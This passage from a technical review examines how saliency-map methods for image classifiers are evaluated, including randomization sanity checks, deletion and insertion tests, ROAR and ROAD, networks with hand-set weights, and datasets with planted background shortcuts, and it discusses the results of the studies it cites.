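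Binder and colleagues began their study because two kinds of test ranked the methods in nearly opposite orders. They tested the methods on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, using the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images. In the randomization test, guided backpropagation did poorly compared with the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. In the second test, they blurred the 30 image regions that each map ranked highest and recorded how far the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did substantially better on this test than the three gradient-based methods.

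They argue that the removal test is more relevant because it examines the trained network that people use, rather than a partly random network that is useful to nobody. They concede that blurring patches creates unnatural images and that replacing the patches with something else would give different results.

The two outcomes are compatible. Blurring the main object lowers the class probability, so a map that finds the object scores well even if it would be the same for every class. The randomization test checks whether the map depends on the layers that choose the class. Guided backpropagation can find the object and still fail this test, but a user who wants to know why the network preferred one class to another needs a map that depends on those layers.

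### Repaired tests and later uses

Binder and colleagues suggest comparing maps only on pixels to which the intact layers respond, and leaving out whatever passes through skip connections. Both changes would have to be tailored to each network, so the test would no longer be general. They also suggest randomizing from the bottom up, which removes the strong activations at their source.

Hedström and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, propose two other fixes for the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT uses repeated sampling to reduce the influence of noise on the result. Efficient MPRT randomizes the whole network and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes, instead of comparing maps. They report that both variants make the test more reliable, and they present them again in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024).

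The random dots fail Efficient MPRT, as they should, because they are as complex before randomization as after. But guided backpropagation could pass, even though it ignores the last layers. Its map shows more of the photograph for a random network than for a trained one, so randomization would probably make the map more complex. Efficient MPRT also skips the intermediate steps of the cascade, so it cannot show which layers a map depends on.

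Arun and colleagues (2021) applied the original randomization test to eight methods on chest X-rays in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. Five methods failed on a network that detected collapsed lungs, but only two failed on a network that detected pneumonia. The difference supports Yona and Greenfeld's point that whether a method passes can depend on the task.

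*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied cascading randomization to HiT, a vision transformer designed to show how individual image patches affect its classification. The maps changed greatly, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

### What a failure or a pass can prove

Passing the test does not support the conclusion about HiT. For example, a method could seed a random number generator with the network's weights and draw its map from the output. The map would be the same every time for one network, and completely different if a single weight changed. The method would pass every version of the test that compares maps, yet its maps would contain no information about which pixels matter.

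Failing a randomization test can prove more about a method than passing it, but only with a control that rules out the network as the source of the similarity between maps. Suppose a network computes one feature h(x) and every logit is a multiple of it, w_k · h(x). Randomizing the last layer changes only the multiples, so after rescaling for display, a faithful map looks the same as before or like its negative. The similarity then comes from the network, not from a flaw in the method. For this reason, Binder and colleagues recommend using the score only to check whether randomization has any effect on a method's maps, and never to choose between methods whose maps do change.

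Gradient maps serve as a control for guided backpropagation and the z-plus rule. On the same networks and images, gradient maps changed with the choice of logit and under randomization. Because the gradient is an exact derivative, these changes show that the networks' responses to small changes in the pixels did differ. The guided backpropagation and z-plus maps stayed nearly the same, so they do not explain why the network chose one class over another, although they may still show which parts of an image activated the early layers.

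The gradient passes the randomization tests, but this does not prove that it is faithful, because the gradient is still zero for an input whose effect on the output has levelled off.

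## Experiments that remove the pixels ranked highest

Removal tests change the image and leave the trained network as it is. If a map correctly ranks pixels by how much they raise a class score, removing the top-ranked pixels first should lower the score faster than removing pixels in random order. Bach and colleagues used a version called pixel flipping on LRP maps. Another version, region perturbation, removes a patch of neighbouring pixels at each step. Binder and colleagues used it in the blurring test on which guided backpropagation did well.

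### Deletion, insertion and the area under a curve

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko popularized a pair of removal tests in 2018. Deletion starts from the full image and removes pixels in order from highest attribution to lowest. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. The network scores the image after every step, and the test result is the area under the curve of these scores. A good map gives a small area for deletion, because the score falls early, and a large area for insertion, because the score recovers early.

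Here are some made-up class probabilities:

| Share of pixels removed or restored | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, order from a map | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Deletion, random order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Insertion, order from a map | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Insertion, random order | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

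The area for each interval is its width times the average of the probabilities at its two ends, and the total area is the sum over all intervals. For the first row, the total is 0.25 · (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.25.

The two random rows have the same area because restoring a random quarter of the pixels to an empty image produces the same kind of picture as removing a random three quarters from the full image. The two random curves should therefore mirror each other if both tests use the same replacement for missing pixels.

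Deletion and insertion use only the ranking of the pixels, not the size of their attributions. In the study-room example, occlusion and the Shapley value give different numbers, but both rank the book first, with the desk and lamp tied for second. Deletion therefore can't distinguish between the two methods.

### Scores that fall because the image looks odd

Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) caution in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that removal tests create inputs the model has never seen. The score may therefore fall because the network is reacting to the holes, as it may with LIME's masked images, rather than because it has lost its evidence.

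Suppose an image is a row of four white pixels with value 1, and a network scores how uniform the row is:

S = 1 − |x₁ − x₂| − |x₂ − x₃| − |x₃ − x₄|

Removing a pixel sets it to 0, which is black. Two removal orders give:

| Pixels removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From left to right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Second, fourth, first, third | 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | −0.75 |

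The all-black row scores exactly as high as the all-white one, so the drops in between come entirely from edges that the removal created. The usual reading would instead conclude that the second order comes from a much better map. Scattered holes create more edges than one compact hole, so the test can favour maps made of fine dots over maps made of smooth areas.

The replacement colour can also favour particular methods. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) repeats the criticism that a removal test gives better scores to methods that use the same baseline internally. For example, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel an attribution of zero. This is correct for a test that paints pixels black, because painting a black pixel black changes nothing. If the test paints pixels grey, however, painting the same pixel may change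 the model's output a great deal.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019 to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of odd-looking images. The test removes a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels from both the training and test images, then trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network is trained on images with missing pixels, the gaps themselves should no longer cause errors. If its accuracy still falls sharply, the removed pixels must have carried information about the class.

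Several gradient-based methods did no better than random rankings on this test. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) cites the result as a reason not to judge saliency maps by eye.

The result is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it may seem, because ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, not the one the map explains. Suppose pixels a and b are both 1 in every picture of a cat and 0 in every picture of a dog, and the original network simply outputs a. A faithful map attributes the output entirely to a. But after a is removed, the retrained network can use b and remain 100% accurate. It would be just as accurate if b had been removed at random, so the faithful map scores no better than a random ranking. Photographs contain a lot of this redundancy. A poor ROAR score shows that a new network can classify the images without the removed pixels,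 but the original network may still have relied on them.

Retraining can also hide a loss of information, because the position of the holes may reveal the class. If a map highlights the left side of every cat picture and the right side of every dog picture, the retrained network can classify the images by where the hole is. Its accuracy stays high even if the removal has completely erased the animals.

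### Filling the holes less visibly

ROAD (remove and debias), which Rong and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes the removed areas harder to detect. It estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. For example, if a row has values 2, ?, ?, 5 and each missing value must be the average of the values on either side, the missing values are 3 and 4, which makes the row a smooth ramp. Since the filled image looks less unusual, researchers can test the original network and again ask what it relied on.

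Filling in removed pixels from their neighbours can restore the information that was removed. In a smooth part of an image, a single missing pixel can be predicted almost perfectly from its neighbours, so removing scattered pixels may barely change the picture. Removing a whole eye or wheel, however, leaves a smooth patch with nothing recognizable in it. Filling from neighbours can therefore understate the effect of removing scattered pixels, while filling with a fixed colour can exaggerate it.

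### Eight methods on one protocol

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares most of the methods discussed here on the same 565 test images from 50 ImageNet classes. One test removes about 1% of the pixels at a time by replacing them with the image's average value, then averages the logit over the first fifth of the removals. A second test removes squares 39 pixels wide, each about 3% of the image, and takes the area under the whole curve. Lower scores are better in both tests.

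The comparison includes LRP-gamma, a rule that replaces each weight w with w + γ · max(0, w) before dividing relevance proportionally. Setting γ to zero gives the plain proportional rule, and a very large γ gives nearly the z-plus rule. For the neuron ReLU(3a − b) with a = b = 1 and γ = 1, the contributions become 6 and −1, so the relevance of 2 splits into 2.4 and −0.4.

For methods with adjustable settings, the table shows the version that did best in removal tests on 50 separate images. The alpha-beta row uses one fixed setting.

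| Method | VGG-16, pixels | VGG-16, squares | ResNet-50, pixels | ResNet-50, squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-gamma | 7.89 | 5.08 | 4.43 | 3.93 |
| LRP-epsilon | 8.17 | 5.49 | 4.91 | 4.28 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 9.32 | 6.05 | 5.29 | 4.52 |
| LRP, alpha 2, beta 1 | 9.49 | 5.18 | 4.71 | 4.02 |
| Gradient | 10.96 | 6.47 | 5.91 | 5.03 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11.89 | 6.44 | 5.82 | 4.95 |
| Grad-CAM | 12.47 | 5.64 | 6.15 | 4.34 |
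| LIME | 12.62 | 5.79 | 5.99 | 4.76 |

LRP-gamma comes first in every column. The gradient comes last when the test removes squares, while Grad-CAM and LIME take the last two places when it removes pixels. *Playing the Network Backward* gives no score for a random order, so the table doesn't show whether the worst methods beat chance.

Grad-CAM's rise from the bottom to fourth place on both networks probably reflects the coarseness of its map. Removing squares takes away most of the advantage that fine-grained maps have in the pixel test, where the first pixels removed using Grad-CAM's map all come from one blob and the rest of the object stays intact. Much the same happens with LIME, because it gives all the pixels in a patch the same attribution. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for patches, did even worse than LIME in the pixel test on VGG-16, at 12.82, although it filled missing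 patches with the image's average, nearly the same replacement as the test.

Pixel-to-pixel noise seems to account for part of the gradient's poor score. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, improved the pixel score from 10.96 to 9.24 on VGG-16 and from 5.91 to 5.19 on ResNet-50. Integrated Gradients may have scored worse because it measured contributions relative to a black baseline, while the test used the average value.

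Both tests also order pixels by the size of their attributions and ignore the sign, which penalizes methods that correctly report evidence against a class. If the score is 3a − 4b + 2c and all three inputs equal 1, the correct attributions are (3, −4, 2). Ordering these by size removes b first, and the score rises from 1 to 5. A z-plus map gives b zero, so a and c are removed first, and the score falls to −2 and then −4. The z-plus map therefore gets the better result, even though it assigns nothing to the input with the strongest effect.

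Such biases help explain why LRP with alpha 2 and beta 1 succeeds. Sixt and colleagues had found that its maps on these networks barely depend on the later layers, yet it comes second in three of the four columns. As in the blurring test, locating the main object can be enough for a good score. *Playing the Network Backward* also reproduces the conflict that Binder and colleagues described. Randomizing VGG-16 reduced the gradient map's rank correlation with the original to 0.01, but the LRP-epsilon map, which did far better in the removal tests, kept a correlation of 0.34.

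### How much depends on tuning

The researchers tried 30 settings of LRP-gamma and seven of LRP-epsilon on each convolutional network, but only one each of the gradient, DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM and LIME. On VGG-16, the LRP-gamma setting that did best in the removal tests used γ = 0.1 in every layer. Another setting, which they chose because its maps overlapped well with the objects, used γ = 0.25 in the convolutional layers and other rules elsewhere. It scored 10.07 in the pixel test, compared with 7.89 for the first setting, which would put LRP-gamma in fourth place, behind DeepLIFT. In the test with squares, it scored 5.01, slightly better than the first setting.

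On ResNet-50, LRP-gamma scored 4.53 and 4.43 with its two selected settings and ranked first with either. LRP-epsilon also beat DeepLIFT on both networks with either of its selected settings. So tuning accounts for only part of the ranking.

The LRP-epsilon result does not apply to gradient times input, although the two methods agree on ReLU networks when ε is negligible. In the removal tests, LRP-epsilon performed best with ε = 1 on VGG-16 and ε = 2 on ResNet-50. With ε = 1, a neuron whose inputs sum to 20 passes on 20/21 of its relevance, or 95%, while one whose inputs sum to 0.5 passes on only a third. A large ε therefore reduces the relevance passed on by weakly active neurons, and gradient times input has no such effect.

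### Replacement value and class in breast MRI

Poolpol and colleagues tested saliency maps on a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes: no lesion, benign and malignant. They removed patches in order of importance, using four methods. The first two replaced patches with "black" or "white" values far outside the range in the scans. The third used the lowest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, blocked patches inside the network so that the other patches received nothing from them.

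The table lists the area under each deletion curve. Gradient Attention Rollout combines a transformer's attention weights with gradients. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies gradients and activations position by position instead of averaging the gradients first.

| Order of removal | Black | Lowest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
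| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM beats random order by only 0.008, well within the uncertainty. Switching to attention masking raises that margin to 0.176 and moves HiResCAM from slightly worse than random to clearly better. The areas in the black column are all close to 0.33, the average probability across the three classes that a network would give if it treated every damaged scan alike. The network's confidence apparently collapsed as soon as black patches appeared, whichever parts of the scan they covered.

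In the results of Poolpol and colleagues, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout take the top two places with all four replacements, and the differences between them are small compared with the uncertainty. The choice of replacement does change how much the methods differ from random order, so a bad choice can make useful maps look worthless. This is a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement.

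The choice of class had a larger effect on the ranking. Some attention-based methods produce the same map for every class, so Poolpol and colleagues built comparable versions of the gradient-based methods by averaging their maps over all three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, and its rank dropped from joint first to last. HiResCAM's area hardly changed, from 0.417 to 0.421. The averaged versions also used absolute gradients, so averaging over classes may not be the only cause of Grad-CAM's fall.

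Researchers must also choose whether to track the probability of the predicted class or the true class. This choice matters for a network that was right on only 57% of the test scans. If the network classifies a malignant scan as benign, removing the evidence for "benign" may raise the probability of "malignant". A map that correctly explains the prediction would then fail a test that tracks the true class.

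Poolpol and colleagues list patch size as another choice that can affect the results, but they did not vary it. The difference between removing pixels and removing squares on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 is better evidence about patch size. Poolpol and colleagues' test set had 116 scans, and attention masking works only on transformers.

### A case in which Grad-CAM passes

Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, trained a small convolutional network to recognize 38 hand signs, with 96.37% accuracy. To check whether it used the hand or the background, which included colourful lockers and a whiteboard covered in writing, they ran deletion and insertion tests on 200 test images. The methods they tested included Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradients differently at each position.

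| Order | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |

The area under Grad-CAM's deletion curve is less than half the area for removing pixels in random order, and Grad-CAM also scores much better than random order on insertion. This is good evidence that the network depends on the region around the hand.

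Ahmed and Syfullah describe a blurred replacement for both tests, which should make the two areas for random order about equal. In the breast MRI study they were, at 0.512 for deletion and 0.505 for insertion. Ahmed and Syfullah's areas were 0.211 for deletion and 0.605 for insertion, which suggests that the two tests replaced pixels differently. Each comparison with random order still holds within its own test, but the deletion areas may partly measure how disruptive the replacement was.

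Random order is also a weak baseline, because it removes scattered parts of the image while Grad-CAM removes one connected region. A stricter control would remove a region of the same shape from elsewhere in the image. A program that detects hands without using the classifier would probably pass the test as well. In five misclassified images, Grad-CAM's maps for the true sign and the wrongly predicted sign both highlighted the same hand. The map's cells are 16 pixels wide, which is too coarse to separate fingers, and two signs can differ only in the position of a single finger.

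The Grad-CAM++ maps looked more precise, with tight spots on the fingers, but did worse. Ahmed and Syfullah explain that the network uses the whole hand, so the sharper maps leave out evidence. When they masked each image with its map, confidence fell by 97% for Grad-CAM++ and 54% for Grad-CAM. This result adds little, because the measure gives better scores to maps that cover more of the image. A map with the highest value everywhere would leave the image unchanged and cause no fall. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues left the measure out of their own evaluation because other researchers had found a flaw in it.

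### Whether good scores mean useful maps

Colin and colleagues tested whether attribution maps help people predict what a classifier will do. In experiments with 1,150 participants, each person saw images and the classifier's predictions, either with or without maps. After every five training images, they predicted the classifier's output on seven new images without maps. One control group saw maps unrelated to the classifier, in case any map at all made people pay closer attention.

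The participants worked on one of three tasks:

- **Husky or wolf:** the classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass.
- **Two families of leaves:** the shape of the leaf did not distinguish them, so participants had to find subtler features.
- **Kit fox or red fox:** the classifier was wrong on half of the images shown.

In the husky task, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of the outputs correctly in the last session, compared with 62.9% without maps and 61.4% with the unrelated maps. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly. In the leaf task, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped. None of the six methods helped in the fox task.

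Deletion scores predicted these results poorly. Colin and colleagues found at most a weak relation, possibly negative, and some of the least useful methods had among the best deletion scores. They suggest that focusing too much on faithfulness may make explanations less useful. This claim goes beyond the data, which cover only six methods and two tasks where maps helped. Another explanation is that coarse maps are easier to read but score badly when a test removes pixels one by one. In the husky task, the most useful maps were also the simplest, as measured by how well they compress as image files.

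For the foxes, the problem may be a limitation of any attribution map. A map can correctly mark a fox's ear as important without showing whether the classifier responded to its shape, size or colour. Colin and colleagues found that maps helped less when the regions they highlighted in the two classes looked more alike, and the highlighted parts of the two foxes looked very similar.

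## Networks built so that the true evidence is known

In removal tests, researchers infer from a falling score which pixels the network relied on, but this inference is unreliable because the altered images look unusual. They can avoid it by building the network themselves. If they cut every connection between a region of the image and the output, that region cannot affect the output, so a faithful map must leave it blank. If they set all the weights by hand, they also know which pixels the map must mark.

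Designing the data alone does not establish which evidence a network uses. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both correctly. It was still right every time when shown only the edge objects, but did no better than guessing when shown only the central ones. A map that ignored the centre would be faithful to this network, but would score lower on a test that counted both objects as the correct answer.

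### How Grad-CAM's averaging misplaces evidence

The layers above the last convolutional layer may treat the same channel differently at different positions, but Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradient erases the difference. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this fault and proposed multiplying each activation by its own gradient instead:

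map(p) = Σ_k ∂S/∂A_k(p) · A_k(p)

Their method, HiResCAM, is therefore gradient times input, with the activations of the last convolutional layer as the input.

Suppose the last convolutional layer has two channels and two positions, and a single linear layer computes the score from the left position only:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of channel 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Activation of channel 2 | 1 | 0 |
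| Weight on channel 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Weight on channel 2 | −2 | 0 |
| HiResCAM | 2 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 6 |

The score is 4 · 1 − 2 · 1 = 2, and all of it comes from the left position. The average gradients are 2 for channel 1 and −1 for channel 2, so Grad-CAM gives the left position 2 · 1 − 1 · 1 = 1 and the right position 2 · 3 − 1 · 0 = 6. Grad-CAM therefore gives the right position six times as much relevance as the left, although no change at the right position could affect the score.

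Now suppose the weights are 2 at both positions for channel 1 and −1 at both positions for channel 2. The averages are the same as before, so Grad-CAM returns the same map, (1, 6). This time the map is exactly right, because the score is 2 · (1 + 3) − 1 · (1 + 0) = 7.

Grad-CAM is exact when the layers after the last convolution treat every position alike. Global average pooling followed by one linear layer guarantees this, because the pooling reduces each channel to its average before the linear layer uses it. Standard ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets have this design, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps for them after rescaling. If the last convolutional layer feeds directly into one linear layer, only HiResCAM is exact. VGG-16 ends in three linear layers with ReLUs between them, so neither method is guaranteed to be exact for it.

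Draelos and Carin measured the error as the distance between each map and the actual contributions of the positions to the score. They used versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling, and tested them on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 labelled classes. Grad-CAM's mean distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both on the ResNet. HiResCAM's distance was always 0, which already followed from the proof.

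Grad-CAM's maps looked better than HiResCAM's, though they were less faithful. Their overlap with the objects' outlines was 31.8% on the ResNet and 29.4% on the DenseNet, compared with 29.1% and 28.9% for HiResCAM. Forty-two crowd workers compared the two methods' maps for 250 image-class pairs and, for most classes, judged Grad-CAM's to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM's smoothing can mislead in medicine. For two lung abnormalities in chest scans, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM maps from the same network highlighted the body wall and the heart.

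### A network with a blind strip

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested a network that cannot use the bottom of the image. They took a variant of VGG-16 whose last convolutional layer is a 14 by 14 grid, and permanently set to zero every weight connecting the lower nine rows of the grid to the next layer. The upper five rows receive no input from the bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows of pixels, so those pixels, 24% of the image's area, cannot influence the output. After training on ImageNet, the network classified 66.5% of images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network with those connections intact.

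To provoke the error, Taimeskhanov and colleagues used test images that each showed two animals of the same class, one above the other, with the lower one mostly or entirely in the blind strip. They spliced 100 of these images from photographs and made another 100 with an image generator. They scored each map by taking the square root of the sum of its squared values inside the strip and dividing it by the same quantity for the whole map. A faithful map scores 0, and a uniform one scores √(54/224), or 0.49.

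| Method | Spliced images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0 | 0 |
| Score-CAM | 0.199 | 0.185 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.227 | 0.216 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.288 | 0.285 |

Grad-CAM's score is less than half that of a uniform map, so most of the intensity in Grad-CAM's map lies where the network can use the image. But any score above zero is an error. Score-CAM does only slightly better, although it sets its channel weights by masking the image instead of using gradients. The fault therefore comes from giving a whole channel one weight, however the method calculates it.

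HiResCAM makes the opposite error. Its map is blank over the bottom 61% of the image, but only the bottom 24% cannot affect the network's score. Pixels in the band between can still affect it because each grid cell depends on a wide area of the image, and the areas for the upper cells extend into that band. HiResCAM gives each cell's exact contribution to the score, at least in networks with one final linear layer, but a blank cell does not mean that the pixels beneath it are irrelevant.

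Taimeskhanov and colleagues also analyse untrained networks with one convolutional layer, max-pooling and one linear layer that ignores the lower half of the grid. They prove that with more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image is not black, including in the ignored half. Much of this comes from Grad-CAM's final ReLU. Random channel weights make the sum at any position negative as often as positive, and the ReLU replaces negative sums with zero, so the average is positive. The theorem shows that Grad-CAM's map is not blank in the ignored half, but not that it favours that half.

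### Grids with a separate head for each image

Rao, Böhle and Schiele designed a broader test, DiFull, in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*. They arrange four images in a 2 by 2 grid, pass each one separately through the convolutional layers, and give each its own classification head, so each class score can depend only on its own cell. The top left and bottom right images belong to the same class, so a method that just finds objects of that class will mark both.

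The score is the share of all positive attribution that falls in the correct cell. It is 1 for a perfect map and 0.25 for a uniform one. For comparison, Rao and colleagues ran the methods on an ordinary network that processes the whole grid, with images from four different classes. Attribution outside the target cell is not necessarily wrong there. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, features of one may raise the network's score for the other.

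They applied every method at several depths. To explain the network from a later layer onwards, they treated everything below that layer as fixed preprocessing and that layer's activations as the input. The table summarizes their results on VGG19 and ResNet-152. It includes RISE, which averages many random masks, weighting each by the network's score for the masked image.

| Method | Disconnected grid | Ordinary grid, from the pixels | Ordinary grid, from the last convolutional layer |
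|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation | nearly perfect | poor | poor |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | nearly perfect | poor | good |
| LRP, mainly z-plus | nearly perfect | good | good |
| Grad-CAM | marks both images of the class | very poor | good |
| Occlusion | good | weaker | better |
| RISE | poor | poor | poor |

The nearly perfect results are almost guaranteed, because no signal can travel back through a missing connection. Guided backpropagation passes even though its maps barely depend on the later layers. A map that copied the picture inside the correct cell would also pass, because the test does not check where in the cell the attribution falls. Rao and colleagues therefore call a good score necessary but not sufficient. Whether LRP passes also depends on how the network is written, as the earlier example of an inserted linear layer showed.

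Grad-CAM fails for the same reason as in the two-position example. The gradient is non-zero in only one cell, but Grad-CAM applies the averaged weight to all four. To build the separate heads, however, Rao and colleagues replaced the ResNet's global average pooling with pooling inside each cell, which removed the condition that makes Grad-CAM exact. An ordinary ResNet-152 therefore does not have this fault at its last convolutional layer.

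On the ordinary grid, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM when all three were applied at the last convolutional layer. Part of Grad-CAM's usual advantage therefore comes from explaining only the network's final layers. LRP did well even when applied at the input pixels, which Rao and colleagues attribute to the z-plus rule preserving the signs of the relevance it receives from the last layers. LRP-gamma located the target cell poorly with γ up to 0.01 and well with larger values. The score counts only positive attribution, so it favors rules that suppress negative contributions, whether or not the network's computation depended on those contributions.

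Blurring helped some of the noisy methods. On VGG19, Rao and colleagues smoothed Integrated Gradients maps with a kernel 257 pixels wide. The smoothed maps, computed at the input pixels, located the target cell better than Grad-CAM maps computed at the last layer. To see how smoothing can help, suppose the contributions in the target cell are 5, −4, 3 and −2, and those in another cell are 4, −5, 2 and −3. The target cell holds 8 of the 14 units of positive attribution, or 57%. Averaging within each cell gives 0.5 and −0.5, so the target cell now holds all the positive attribution, because its contributions already had a positive total and the other cell's had a negative one. But the kernel was wider than a 224-pixel cell, so the improvement doesn't show whether the map is accurate on a finer scale.

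Smoothing did not improve gradient times input on networks with batch normalization. Rao and colleagues suggest that centring the activations around zero makes the signs of their contributions almost random and moves the real evidence into the biases, which the map leaves out. They also found no improvement on a VGG19 with added batch normalization, but smoothing still improved Integrated Gradients on an 18-layer ResNet.

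### Weights set by hand

Zhang and colleagues went further and programmed entire networks, so that they knew the evidence pixel by pixel. Their main network names the most common colour in an image of coloured patches. Its basic part detects a whole number n using only ReLUs:

above_n(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − n) − ReLU(x − n − 1))

is_n(x) = ReLU(above_{n−1}(x) − above_n(x))

The function above_n is 1 if x is greater than n and 0 otherwise. The detector is_n is above_(n−1) minus above_n, so for n = 5 it gives 0 − 0 = 0 at x = 4, 1 − 0 = 1 at x = 5, and 1 − 1 = 0 at x = 6. Three such detectors, for the red, green and blue values of a pixel, add up to 3 only if all three match, so ReLU(sum − 2) detects a colour. The remaining layers count the matching pixels to give the colour's logit. After the softmax, each pixel of the winning colour is evidence for the prediction, each pixel of another patch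 colour is evidence against it, and background pixels are neither.

The network also has channels that respond to any colour outside the design and add random amounts to the counts, to imitate how unpredictably trained networks behave on unfamiliar images. The background is a very dark grey, (20, 20, 20), so pure black is an unfamiliar colour.

Zhang and colleagues scored the maps with F1, which combines precision P, the share of the attribution that falls on true evidence, with recall R, how fully the map covers that evidence:

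F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A method fails if its score is below 0.5.

| Method | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, occlusion | dark grey baseline | pass |
| Integrated Gradients, occlusion | black baseline | fail |
| LIME | patches from SAM, a neural segmentation model | pass |
| LIME | Quickshift patches | pass, but below 0.6 |
| LIME | Felzenszwalb patches, from an older algorithm | fail |
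| Deep SHAP | signs ignored | pass |
| Deep SHAP | positive or negative evidence alone | fail |
| Grad-CAM | positive evidence, blurred correct answer | pass |

The failures with a black baseline depend partly on how the absence of evidence is defined. Changing a background pixel from black to dark grey changes this network's output, because black activates the random channels. Attribution to the background is therefore correct relative to black, but it is scored as an error because the scoring treats dark grey as the absence of evidence. This is still a problem in practice, because the two colours look almost the same to a person but lead to different maps, and nobody knows the right baseline for a trained network.

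Deep SHAP's failure is harder to excuse because it gave positive and negative attributions to neighbouring pixels of similar colour, although every pixel of one colour contributes equally. Grad-CAM passed only because Zhang and colleagues blurred the correct attributions to allow for its coarse maps. When they ranked eight methods by F1 score on the positive evidence, Grad-CAM came last and guided backpropagation third.

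Another of their networks counts white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder when the count is divided by 30. LRP, Deep SHAP and Integrated Gradients marked the correct pixels almost perfectly, while guided backpropagation also marked black pixels between the white ones. Black pixels have the value 0, which favors methods that multiply by the input because they give those pixels zero relevance.

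Researchers can also use the known evidence to check the removal tests. On the colour network, the ranking of the eight methods by F1 had a correlation of 0.02 with their ranking by insertion and 0.47 with their ranking by deletion. Without the random channels, the correlations rose to 0.42 and 0.61. This supports the objection that removal tests partly measure a network's reaction to unfamiliar inputs. However, with only eight methods, a correlation of 0.42 could easily arise by chance.

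Hand-set networks also have peculiarities that affect the methods. The function is_n rises in a straight line from 0 at n − 1 to 1 at n, then falls back to 0 at n + 1. Every foreground pixel is exactly at this peak, where the slope jumps from 1 to −1 and the gradient is undefined. A method that uses the gradient there therefore depends on how the software handles a ReLU whose input is exactly zero.

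### Faults planted in trained networks

A compromise is to train a network normally but plant a known fault in its training data. Adebayo and colleagues, who had designed the randomization tests, did this in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). They trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs, using images that showed every bird against sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network then classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the animal paired with them, so it had learned to use the background as a shortcut.

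All the methods highlighted the background to some extent. The researchers compared each map with the same method's map of the background alone, after blanking out the animal's area. Structural similarity (SSIM) ranged from 0.78 for KernelSHAP to 0.98 for VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies over noisy copies of the image. This comparison is lenient, because a method that simply traced the edges in any picture would also score well. Against a plain mask that weights all background pixels equally, VarGrad scored only 0.075, while the gradient scored 0.62 and Integrated Gradients 0.70. The 97% shows only that the background was sufficient, not that the network ignored the animals.

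To test another fault, they reversed the labels of 10% of the training images. Maps for a mislabelled image closely resembled those from a network trained with the correct label, with an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. They sensibly conclude that attributions may not help find wrong labels, but flaws in the methods may not have caused the similarity. The network reproduced only 93.2% of its training labels, so it may never have learned up to two thirds of the wrong ones. Even where it learned a wrong label, its evidence for "dog" and for "bird" may have been in the same pixels.

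Resetting the upper layers of VGG-16 to random weights separated the methods more clearly. The maps from guided backpropagation, deconvolution, Deep Taylor, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and one composite LRP preset hardly changed, which agrees with the theory and experiments described earlier.

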